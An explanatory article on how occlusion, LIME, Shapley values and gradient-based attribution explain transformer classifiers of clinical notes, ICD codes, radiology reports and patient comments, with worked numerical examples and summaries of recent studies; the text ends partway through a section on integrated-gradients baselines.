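# Explaining medical text classifiers: attribution methods for clinical notes and patient sentiment

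## Medical text classifiers and what it means to explain them

A medical text classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels from a fixed list to a piece of health-related writing. Hospitals and researchers run them on discharge summaries, radiology reports, journal abstracts and the comments that patients leave about their doctors. Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process a passage as a whole and represent each word based on the words around it. They are accurate on many of these tasks, but people can't read the reason for a particular label from a network's hundreds of millions of parameters. Attribution methods try to explain the label afterwards by scoring how much each part of the text raised or lowered the model's output.

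### From a text to a label

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words ("as" and "pirin" for "aspirin"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers then combine these lists, so that the numbers for "disease" also carry information about the words "small vessel" before it. A final layer converts the result into a probability for each label.

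*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) gives the formal version for ICD coding, the assignment of codes from the International Classification of Diseases to a patient's record. A discharge summary is a sequence of tokens $x = (t_1, \dots, t_N)$, and the model $f$ returns

$$f(x) = [p_1, p_2, \dots, p_L],$$

one probability for each of $L$ codes. The model assigns every code whose probability passes a threshold between 0 and 1, so one summary can end up with a dozen codes or with none. A sentiment classifier usually has to settle on a single label, and returns the most probable. Either way, an attribution explains one number: the probability of one label for one text (or the raw score behind that probability).

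### Four systems and the cost of their mistakes

Patient comments are the most plentiful of these texts. The UK's Friends and Family Test, a national survey of patients' experience, had collected 75 million responses by the end of 2019 and was growing by about 1.3 million a month, according to *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback*. In Norway, Norman, Storset and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to sort comments about general practitioners (GPs) as positive, negative, mixed or neutral, as described in *Exploiting survey and online patient experience comments in general practice*. On survey comments held back from training, it reached an average F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, but on neutral comments from a doctor-rating website its F1 was 43.8. F1 combines the share of a label's true cases that the model finds with the share of comments given that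 label that actually belong to it. Norman and colleagues propose the share of positive and negative comments per GP as a measure of patient experience. They included GPs with as few as ten comments, and for a GP with ten, one misclassified comment moves the share by ten percentage points.

Clinical notes are written by staff, not patients. *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports* (Courtman, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,038 head MRI reports that two radiologists had labelled for any abnormality and for small vessel disease, a common finding in older brains. On the 408 test reports, the models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for abnormality and 0.93 for small vessel disease. They were intended to help remove confounding scans from a study of early Parkinson's disease, so errors would make the study's dataset less reliable.

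Errors in classifying other notes could harm the patient. In *Training Language Models for Estimating Priority Levels in Ultrasound Examination Waitlists*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) ranked requests for ultrasound scans by urgency, and their best model placed 14 of 204 test requests more than one level too low. In live use, such errors could make patients wait longer, though the hospital did not act on the output. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, a systematic review, describes a model that screens notes for active bleeding before an alert recommends treatment to prevent blood clots. If the model missed a bleed, the alert could prompt a doctor to give blood thinners to a patient who is already bleeding.

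The first effect of ICD coding errors is financial, because a patient's codes, together with the main diagnosis, set how much the hospital is paid, as Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Anatomy of Evidence*. Human coders at a Malaysian teaching hospital got the main diagnosis right in 340 of 445 records (76.4%), as Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) found in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*. They list misallocated resources, flawed health policy and poor research data among the consequences of coding errors. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, puts improper payments in Medicare Part C, the privately run plans, at $23.67 billion, or 6.09% of the total, in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), mostly because the plans' documents did not support the diagnoses they had submitted. The figure does not measure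 fraud or AI error, but it shows how much money can depend on diagnosis codes. Models already help with coding. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomised trial in which ten certified coders spent less time coding with a model's help and stayed as accurate.

Medical abstracts carry the least direct risk. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) used a model with no training on labelled abstracts to sort 5,000 abstracts into five disease categories. The model correctly labelled 85.7% of the abstracts on neoplasms (tumours) but only 6% of those on general pathological conditions, and it labelled 326 of the 1,000 general abstracts as neoplasms. One of these was a study of the safety of lung biopsy in 169 outpatients,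 for which the single word "biopsy" dominated the prediction. Anyone searching by category would miss that paper or find it among the cancer studies.

### What an attribution looks like

Take an invented MRI report of two short sentences: "No acute infarct. Mild small vessel disease." Suppose a classifier gives the label "small vessel disease" a probability of 0.80, and gives it 0.45 when a mask hides every word. The masked text is the baseline, the reference point for the scores. An attribution method might divide the difference of 0.35 like this:

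| No | acute | infarct | Mild | small | vessel | disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

A positive score means that the word raised the probability of this label, and a negative score means the word lowered it. The scores here add up to 0.35, a property that some methods guarantee and others do not. The scores describe the model, not the patient. A radiologist knows that "No" applies to the infarct and not to the vessels, so its score of −0.22 suggests that the model wrongly carried the negation from one sentence into the next.

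Courtman and colleagues found a real case of this. They used SHAP, which derives scores from many partly masked copies of a text, and added up the scores of word pieces to get one score per word. In an abnormal report that the models had labelled normal, they had apparently applied the "No" in the first sentence to the second as well.

A local explanation consists of scores for one text and one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its texts, and researchers often build one by pooling local scores. When Courtman and colleagues did so, "No" was among the most informative words for normal reports, as a radiologist would hope. The pooled list did not reveal the misfire. But a single misfire is little evidence of how often the model makes that mistake, so anyone responsible for such a system needs both kinds of explanation.

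### Explaining a model or building a readable one

All of the explanations above are post-hoc, meaning that someone trains a model for accuracy and computes the reasons later. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. In a logistic regression on word counts, each word has one fixed weight, and the weights of the words present add up to the score. The list of weights is the model, so it needs no separate explanation.

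The drawback is that such models mostly lose word order and context, which matter a great deal in medical prose. Norman and colleagues also tried a linear support vector machine, which likewise adds up weighted features, on their survey comments. Its average F1 was 58.1, compared with 86.4 for the transformer. A gap that large does much to explain why people put up with post-hoc methods. However, the result comes from one task in one language, and a simple model may do well where a few words determine the label.

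Attention has features of both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. Attention weights are the numbers inside a transformer that set how much each token draws on the others, and they are easy to display as a heat map over a note. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers in *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*. They reserve "interpretable" for models with transparency built in and place attention in that group, but they warn that attention weights have no simple linear relationship with a model's output. The weights are only part of the computation, so reading them as reasons for the output needs separate evidence. In practice, a heat map is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a model that a doctor could follow from start to finish.

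### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be good in two separate ways. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing a human expert finds it. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg and treat it as central to the field.

A hospital trains a classifier to flag pneumonia. Most of its pneumonia patients are on ward 7B, and every note opens with the name of the ward. A new note reads: "Ward 7B. Fever, productive cough, crackles at right base." The model returns a probability of 0.94. Deleting the three clinical findings lowers the probability only to 0.92, but deleting the ward instead lowers it to 0.31. The model has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound clinical reason for it.

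Suppose one attribution method highlights "productive cough" and "crackles", while another highlights "Ward 7B", and the classifier is in fact relying on the ward name. The first explanation is plausible to a doctor but unfaithful to the model. The second is faithful, although it looks like an error. A doctor who trusts the first will learn about the shortcut only when a pneumonia patient turns up on a different ward.

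Explanations of real classifiers can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from discharge summaries whether kidney-stone patients had stayed in hospital longer than the median. When they collected the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of 20 summaries, "no", "and", "Your" and stray underscores were among the most frequent. They regard this as a weakness of the explanation method, and it may well be, but a perfectly faithful method would produce the same list if the model had learned to rely on formatting. Only a test on the model itself can show whether the fault lies in the method or the model.

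### Who is asking

*A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques applied on Biomedical use case* (Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, 2021) defines explainability as the details and reasons that make a model's functioning clear to whoever receives the explanation. For a medical classifier, the recipient may be any of four people, who want different things.

The developer wants to know which cues drive the classifier's output and which of them to train away. Faithfulness matters most here, because a convincing explanation that identifies the wrong cue leads the developer to fix the wrong problem.

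A clinician or billing coder checking a patient's record wants to know whether the label is right and where the record supports it. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that a coder cannot verify or revise a predicted code without evidence, and the records that Beckh and colleagues studied average about 2,000 words. Highlighting genuine evidence helps these readers check the record even if the model never relied on that evidence, but in that case the highlight would mislead a developer who wants to know what the model used.

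An auditor asks whether the system is sound across thousands of cases and whether anyone can reconstruct a disputed case. Beckh and colleagues note that opaque models have difficulty when outside authorities assess them.

Patients want to know why this happened to them and what would have changed it. Word scores are a poor answer because they show how a probability moved but not what the hospital then did with the label. Patients' legal entitlements are a separate matter.

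### From heat maps to measurement

Of the 42 papers from 2018 to 2022 in Huang and colleagues' review, only three evaluated their explanations in any dedicated way, and two of those relied on the qualitative judgement of developers or clinicians. Attention was the most common technique, used in 11 papers, while LIME and SHAP, which both perturb the text, were used in three each. Local explanations outnumbered global ones by 37 to 5. Most of the data was private and only five teams shared their code, so outsiders could seldom repeat the work.

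Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues describe a shift since then from looking at explanations to measuring them. Researchers now check that an explanation depends on the model and is not an artefact of the data, and that it holds steady under small changes to the text. They can also measure plausibility using the MDACE dataset, in which professional coders have marked 9,499 evidence spans, the stretches of a record that justify a code. By the same account, most applied studies still run a single method and inspect the result by eye. Courtman and colleagues' radiology study, published in January 2026, is one of them.

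A fuller attribution study goes through these steps:

1. Choose the model, the text and the label to explain, and fix the baseline.
2. Score every token, either by removing words and rerunning the model or by reading gradients and attention from inside it.
3. Group the token scores into words, phrases and clinical concepts.
4. Test faithfulness by changing the text and recording how the output moves.
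5. Test plausibility by comparing the highlighted text with the evidence spans that experts marked.
6. Hand the explanations to the people who will use them, and count how many of the model's errors they catch with and without that help.

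## Scoring words by removing them: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

An analyst can find out whether a word matters to a classifier by removing it and running the model again. This requires only the model's output probabilities, not access to its internals, so it works on any classifier that returns them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published explanation methods are versions of this idea. The methods differ in how they remove parts of the input, which output they track, and how they combine the results into a score for each part.

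Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applied three of these methods to their medical abstracts, namely occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The three can give very different scores for the same text even when the analyst makes no mistake, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a classifier reads triage notes and returns the probability that the patient has cardiac symptoms. One note reads "denies chest pain". If "chest pain" counts as a single part, the note has two parts, and removing them in every combination gives four texts:

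| Text the model reads | Output |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.10 |
| denies | 0.08 |
| chest pain | 0.80 |
| denies chest pain | 0.12 |

The model handles the negation well. $D$ is the full set of $d$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ remain. Here $d = 2$ and $v(D) = 0.12$.

### Occlusion

For occlusion, the analyst runs the model on the full text, removes one part, runs it again and records the difference:

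$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

"Chest pain" scores 0.12 − 0.08 = +0.04, and "denies" scores 0.12 − 0.80 = −0.68. Occlusion runs the model $d + 1$ times for a text with $d$ parts, or 301 times for a 300-word note, so it takes much less computation than LIME or Shapley values.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used an early version of occlusion on film reviews. They erased words one at a time and recorded how the log-likelihood of the correct label changed. Because they tracked the correct label rather than the model's prediction, a negative score marked a word that pushed the model towards the wrong label. Examples were "skip", in a review that urged people to skip work to see the film, and "shame", which described a film's subject rather than its quality. Lists of these words showed the kinds of sentence the model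 got wrong, including those with irony or concessions.

Occlusion works poorly on repeated information, which is common in clinical notes. Suppose a note mentions both "chest pain" and "angina", and the model returns 0.10 with neither term, 0.90 with either one and 0.92 with both. Removing one term leaves the other, so each scores only +0.02, although together they raise the output by 0.82. Covert and colleagues warn that a group of related features can receive scores near zero while being collectively important.

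### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a text classifier, the analyst starts from the empty text, adds the parts back one by one, and credits each part with the change it causes in the classifier's output. That change depends on which parts are already present, so the analyst repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

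The example has two orders. If "denies" comes first, the output goes from 0.10 to 0.08 to 0.12, so "denies" gets −0.02 and "chest pain" gets +0.04. If "chest pain" comes first, the output goes from 0.10 to 0.80 to 0.12, so "chest pain" gets +0.70 and "denies" gets −0.68. The averages are +0.37 for "chest pain" and −0.35 for "denies". In general,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

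where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

The Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the empty text, here 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. Parts that always change the output by the same amount get the same value, and a part that never changes it gets zero. In the note with "chest pain" and "angina", each term gets +0.41, so neither is missed because the other repeats it.

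Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the total matches the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. People often give this result as their reason for preferring SHAP, but it holds only once the analyst has decided what "removing" a word means. Two analysts who use different removal rules will get different scores, even though both sets are proper Shapley values.

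Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because they need the model's output for every subset of parts, which takes $2^d$ runs for $d$ parts. That is 4 runs for two parts, about a million for 20 and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300, so in practice people estimate the values. One way is to sample random orders, and 100 orders of a 300-word note take about 30,000 runs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs by fitting a regression to sampled subsets, a technique borrowed from LIME.

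### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one text, so that a linear formula can stand in for it there. For text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete or mask a random selection of words in each.
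2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

If $z_{ki}$ is 1 when copy $k$ contains word $i$ and 0 when it does not, $y_k$ is the model's output for that copy and $\pi_k$ is the copy's weight, LIME picks the coefficients $b$ that minimise

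$$\sum_k \pi_k \Bigl(y_k - b_0 - \sum_i b_i z_{ki}\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(b).$$

The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many words may have a score at all.

For "denies chest pain", use each of the four texts once, leave out $\Omega$, and give the full note a weight of 1, each one-part text 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. The best fit is about

$$0.54 + 0.17 \times \text{chest pain} - 0.55 \times \text{denies}.$$

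No linear formula can match all four outputs, because the effect of "denies" depends on what follows it. This formula is close for the full note (0.16, against a true 0.12) but far off for the empty text (0.54, against 0.10), where the error has little effect on the fit because the weight is small.

LIME runs the classifier once for each copy, and by default it makes 5,000 copies whatever the length of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

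LIME's best-known text example shows why such scores are useful. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Held-out accuracy could not reveal this problem because the held-out posts had the same headers.

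### Why all three are right

| Method | "denies" | "chest pain" | Sum | Model runs for 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.68 | +0.04 | −0.64 | 301 |
| LIME | −0.55 | +0.17 | −0.38 | 5,000 by default |
| Shapley values | −0.35 | +0.37 | +0.02 | about $2 \times 10^{90}$ if exact |

An occlusion score measures how much the model's output changes when part of a note is removed. Taking "chest pain" out of "denies chest pain" changes almost nothing, because the model already gives the phrase little weight after "denies". A Shapley value is a part's fair share of the difference between the model's output on the full note and its output on an empty one. By that measure "chest pain" matters a great deal, since it raises the output by 0.70 whenever it is added first. LIME's scores are the coefficients of the linear formula that best predicts the model's output on partly deleted copies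 of the note, with the closest copies weighted most.

The methods are also closely related. Covert and colleagues prove that LIME's regression, without the penalty, reproduces other methods when the analyst changes the weights. In the example, setting the empty text's weight to 0 gives the occlusion scores exactly. Giving all four texts equal weight gives the Shapley values, +0.37 and −0.35. (With more than two parts, equal weights give a related quantity called the Banzhaf value, and Shapley values require different weights.) The scores in the table therefore differ only because the methods give different weights to texts that are far from the original.

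LIME and Kernel SHAP differ in how much weight they give to copies of a text with most of the words removed. For a ten-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a copy with one word left the same weight as a copy with one word missing, and about 70 times the weight of a copy with five words left. LIME's default weights are 0.98 for the copy with one word missing and 0.02 for the copy with one word left. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its scores need not add up to the model's output. This matters to someone who wants the whole probability divided among the words. A doctor who wants to know which word in a note changed the result may be better off with occlusion.

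None of the three methods shows the most important fact about this model, which is that "denies" has little effect alone (−0.02) but a large one next to "chest pain" (−0.68). Each method gives a part a single score, which can't show how that part's effect depends on the others. Someone who sees +0.37 for "chest pain" in a note that rules chest pain out could easily conclude that the model failed to account for the negation, when it did account for it. Scoring larger units helps in some cases, and Owen values extend the Shapley calculation to words grouped into phrases.

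### What LIME recovers from a text

What occlusion and Shapley values measure is clear from their definitions. It is less obvious what LIME's scores estimate, because they come from a random procedure. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) works out what the scores estimate in LIME's standard text software.

The software first picks a number of words to delete, with every number from 1 to $d$ equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. If it deletes $s$ of the $d$ distinct words, the copy's weight is

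$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls off and is 0.25 by default. A copy that keeps half its words has a weight of 0.50.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that as the number of copies grows, the scores settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings. When the bandwidth is large, so that all copies count about equally, the score for word $j$ is, up to a constant and a small error, approximately

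$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ present}].$$

LIME's score for a word is the model's average output over copies of the text that keep the word, minus the typical average over copies that keep some other word. The scores are also sensible for models simple enough to check by hand. If the model is a rule such as "positive when 'food' is present", LIME gives "food" a large score and the other words scores near zero. If the model is linear, each word's score is about 1.36 times its coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which is higher for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere.

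This is reassuring, but it is not a guarantee for clinical transformers. The analysis assumes a model that takes TF-IDF values as input, and these ignore word order, which transformers depend on. Mardaoui and Garreau also know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, with the same model and text, the score for the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so heat maps made at these two settings would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about the word.

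When LIME in its standard form deletes a word, it deletes every occurrence, which matters a lot for medical notes. A discharge summary may contain "no fever", "no chest pain" and "no known allergies", and LIME gives all of these a single score for "no". It therefore can't show that the model applied one "no" correctly and another wrongly. The opening figure in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper avoids this problem by treating "no fatigue" as one item in a list of symptoms that count for or against flu, but ordinary notes aren't already divided into such items.

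### Choices the analyst must record

The scores depend on settings, so readers can't reproduce or properly judge an explanation without knowing them. Any report should include LIME's bandwidth and at least four other settings.

**Output scale.** The example used probabilities, but many analysts use log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are closer to the raw score inside the network. On that scale, the Shapley values for the same note are +2.02 for "chest pain" and −1.81 for "denies", and the occlusion scores are +0.45 and −3.38. The words keep the same order here, but in other texts the order can change. For example, raising a probability from 0.98 to 0.99 is the same size of effect as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 on the probability scale, but about 18 times as large on the log-odds scale. The analyst should also state which label the scores refer to, since Li and colleagues' negative scores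 would mean something else if they had tracked the label the model predicted.

**Number of samples.** Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times at the default 5,000 copies on a review with 35 distinct words, and the scores stayed close to the values their theory predicts. Clinical documents are much longer. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) worked with cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. They found that at 5,000 copies, the explanation of a single report changed from one run to the next. After repeated runs on hundreds of reports, they concluded that about 50,000 copies was close to the minimum for a stable result. That raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes, or roughly 80 hours per 1,000 reports. They also found SHAP prohibitively slow, and switched to a gradient-based method.

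No formula gives the right number of copies in advance. Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem gives a sufficient number, but it grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default bandwidth it includes a factor of more than $10^{69}$. This is a worst-case guarantee, and their own experiment shows that far fewer copies can be enough. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that there is no known minimum number of copies that makes LIME stable. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compares text explanations at different sample counts and advises against counts as small as 500, which some earlier studies had used. The practical course is to raise the number until repeated runs agree, as Dhaubhadel and colleagues did.

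Too few samples can also make a method look worse than it is. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on hospital codes and laboratory results, not on text. In a test of whether the highlighted features drove the prediction, LIME did worse than random highlighting in 3 of 9 combinations of model and task, while Kernel SHAP beat random highlighting in all 9. But they gave LIME only 200 samples per patient. Using many more would hardly have been practical, since they estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in their mortality dataset would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP.

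A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random generator, and the same seed always produces the same masked copies. *Green LIME* (2025) names instability between runs as the most frequent criticism of LIME and traces it to this random sampling. Fixing the seed lets someone else reproduce the explanation exactly, which an auditor will want, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. If different seeds give different top words, fixing one only hides the problem, so it is better to run several and report how much the scores vary. Even scores that agree across runs can come from a linear formula that fits the model poorly. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's known problems, lists stability separately from fidelity, which is how well the formula matches the model.

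The analyst can delete a word or, as Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues did for occlusion, replace it with something neutral. A transformer may treat the two differently. The example model returns 0.80 for "chest pain" alone, which gives "denies" an occlusion score of −0.68. If the model returned 0.60 for a placeholder followed by "chest pain", the score would be −0.48.

Covert and colleagues argue that the most principled way to remove a feature is to average the model's output over whatever might plausibly have appeared in its place, given the rest of the text. A fixed replacement approximates this only if the features are independent of one another and the model is linear, and neither is true of a transformer reading clinical prose. Averaging also changes the question, because it compares a word with what doctors usually write in that position rather than with no word at all. If half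 of the likely words before "chest pain" were negations (output 0.12) and half were affirmations (0.80), the average would be 0.46, and "denies" would score 0.12 − 0.46 = −0.34.

### Text that nobody would write

Whichever rule the analyst picks, most of the altered copies are off-manifold, meaning they are unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output for them may mean little. For example, the model's output of 0.08 for a note containing only the word "denies" goes into both the occlusion score and the Shapley value for "chest pain", although no triage nurse would write such a note. *Learning to Explain* (2026) counts this among the main weaknesses of perturbation methods, since a change in the output might be due to the missing word or to the unnatural text that remains.

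The methods differ in how much they rely on heavily cut copies of a note. Occlusion uses only copies with a single part missing, which are often still readable. Shapley values give each subset size the same total weight, so for a 300-word note, about half the weight in each word's score falls on copies with more than half the words removed. LIME also generates heavily cut copies, but its default weights mostly discount them.

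### The kidney-stone study

Miok and colleagues looked for these problems in their model, which classifies kidney-stone patients' hospital stays as long or short. They trained a version of the transformer ModernBERT on 467 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. The model takes up to 1,024 tokens of each summary as input. They used LIME to explain its predictions in three demonstrations.

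In the first, they took 20 summaries and deleted the ten highest-scoring tokens one at a time, starting from the top, while tracking the probability of the model's original prediction. Deleting the top one or two tokens typically caused a sharp drop, but after three or four, further deletions made little difference. Deleting random tokens caused a more gradual decline. So LIME did find words that the model depended on, but most of the words in a top-ten list added little. The order of deletion may exaggerate this, since a lower-ranked token might have mattered more if the ones above it had still been in the text. Lists shown to doctors should probably be shortened, or at least mark the point after which words have little effect.

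Stopwords and underscores ranked high on the list from the second demonstration. When Miok and colleagues filtered them out, "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" rose to the top. The filtered list looks much more like medical reasoning, but the filter changed only the display, and the model may still use the underscores. In MIMIC-IV notes, underscores replace names and dates, and a longer stay could leave more of them. The way LIME deletes words may also have pushed "no" and "and" up the list, because removing every "and" at once disturbs a summary far more than removing one "cystoscopy". Miok and colleagues don't say whether they used the setting that removes all occurrences of a word together, but the altered note they print is consistent with it, since all four uses of "and" are gone and both uses of "with" remain.

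The third demonstration used an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain. LIME masked the note in 500 random ways. The model gave a probability above 0.75 for a long stay to 86 of the 500 variants (17.2%), including some with only ten tokens left. One variant that ended "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin" scored 0.778.

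Miok and colleagues take this as evidence of a fundamental flaw in perturbation methods. The example does show that the model can make confident predictions about text no clinician would write, and that LIME fits its formula partly to such outputs. It is harder to say how badly this distorts the scores. They don't report the probability for the intact note, so we can't tell whether 0.778 is surprisingly high for the broken one. The broken note also still mentions diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, from which a person might guess a long stay too. And the model was trained only on kidney-stone patients, so a chest-pain admission was unlike its training data even before LIME removed any words.

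They also list instability among LIME's failings, but they did not measure it by explaining the same summary twice and comparing the results. They infer it from LIME's random sampling, which may make its results vary, and describe the third demonstration as showing this indirectly. The direct evidence for long medical documents comes from Dhaubhadel and colleagues' repeated runs, which used a different kind of network and reports up to three times as long. A simple check for the kidney-stone model would have been to explain the same 20 summaries with ten different seeds and count how many of the top ten tokens appear each time.

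## Scoring words from inside the model: gradients and attention

An analyst who has the model's weights can score every word without deleting any. The scores come from the network's attention weights or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. Both take far less computation than running the model on thousands of masked copies of the text.

### Input-times-gradient

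A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, a list of $D$ numbers (often 768). Let $X_{id}$ be number $d$ in the embedding of token $i$, and let $F$ be the output to explain. The gradient $\partial F/\partial X_{id}$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as $X_{id}$ changes. If the gradient is 2, raising $X_{id}$ by 0.01 raises $F$ by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass.

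In a linear model, a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. The gradient is the nearest thing a deep network has to a coefficient, so the simplest gradient method multiplies it by the input and adds up the products for each token:

$$s_i = \sum_{d=1}^{D} X_{id}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial X_{id}}.$$

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, a paper on medical coding, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) turn the $D$ products into one score by taking their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, instead of adding them. Suppose a token has the products 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1. Their sum is −0.1 and their norm is 0.59. If all three signs flip, the sum becomes +0.1 but the norm is still 0.59. A heat map of norms can therefore show "denies" and "chest pain" in the same colour, although one lowers the output and the other raises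 it. That may be good enough for a billing coder who wants to find the relevant lines, but a developer checking how the model handles negation needs the sign.

A simplified version of the triage classifier shows what can go wrong. Let $c$ stand for "chest pain" and $n$ for "denies", each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let

$$F = c(1-n).$$

The output is 1 for "chest pain" and 0 for "denies chest pain". The gradient is $1-n$ with respect to $c$ and $-c$ with respect to $n$. At the full note, where both are 1, input-times-gradient gives "chest pain" a score of 0 and "denies" a score of −1. Occlusion gives the same scores for this function. They add up to −1, even though the output is 0 for both the full note and an empty one.

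"Chest pain" scores 0 because the output is flat in $c$ once "denies" is present. A common cause of such flat regions is saturation, where more evidence no longer changes the output after a certain point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit even though it caused the entire rise. A discharge summary that mentions pneumonia a dozen times could produce the same effect.

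### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to collect gradients all the way from a baseline $X'$ to the actual input $X$ instead of only at the end. The score for token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_{d=1}^{D} (X_{id}-X'_{id})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(X'+\alpha(X-X')\bigr)}{\partial X_{id}}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. In the example, the line runs from (0,0) to (1,1), so $c$ and $n$ both equal $\alpha$. The gradient for "chest pain" is $1-\alpha$, which averages +1/2, and the gradient for "denies" is $-\alpha$, which averages −1/2. The two scores add up to 0, the difference between the model's outputs for the full note and the empty one.

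Like Shapley values, the scores always add up to $F(X) - F(X')$, a property called completeness. It holds for summed scores but not for norms. Completeness also handles saturation, because a token that alone accounts for a change in the output can't get a score of zero.

Shapley values for this example are also +1/2 and −1/2, but the two methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first goes from 0 to 1 while the second goes from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole line. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

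They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under different sets of axioms. As with SHAP, these proofs assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

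Like the scores from removal methods, these scores don't show how words interact, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. A model with the formula $(c-n)/2$, in which "denies" lowers the output whether or not chest pain is mentioned, would get the same scores, +1/2 and −1/2. An analyst can't tell from these scores which of the two models has learned what negation does.

### Baselines, steps and the adding-up check

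Changing the baseline changes the comparison, and often the scores:

| Baseline | "chest pain" | "denies" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "chest pain" only | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "denies" only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

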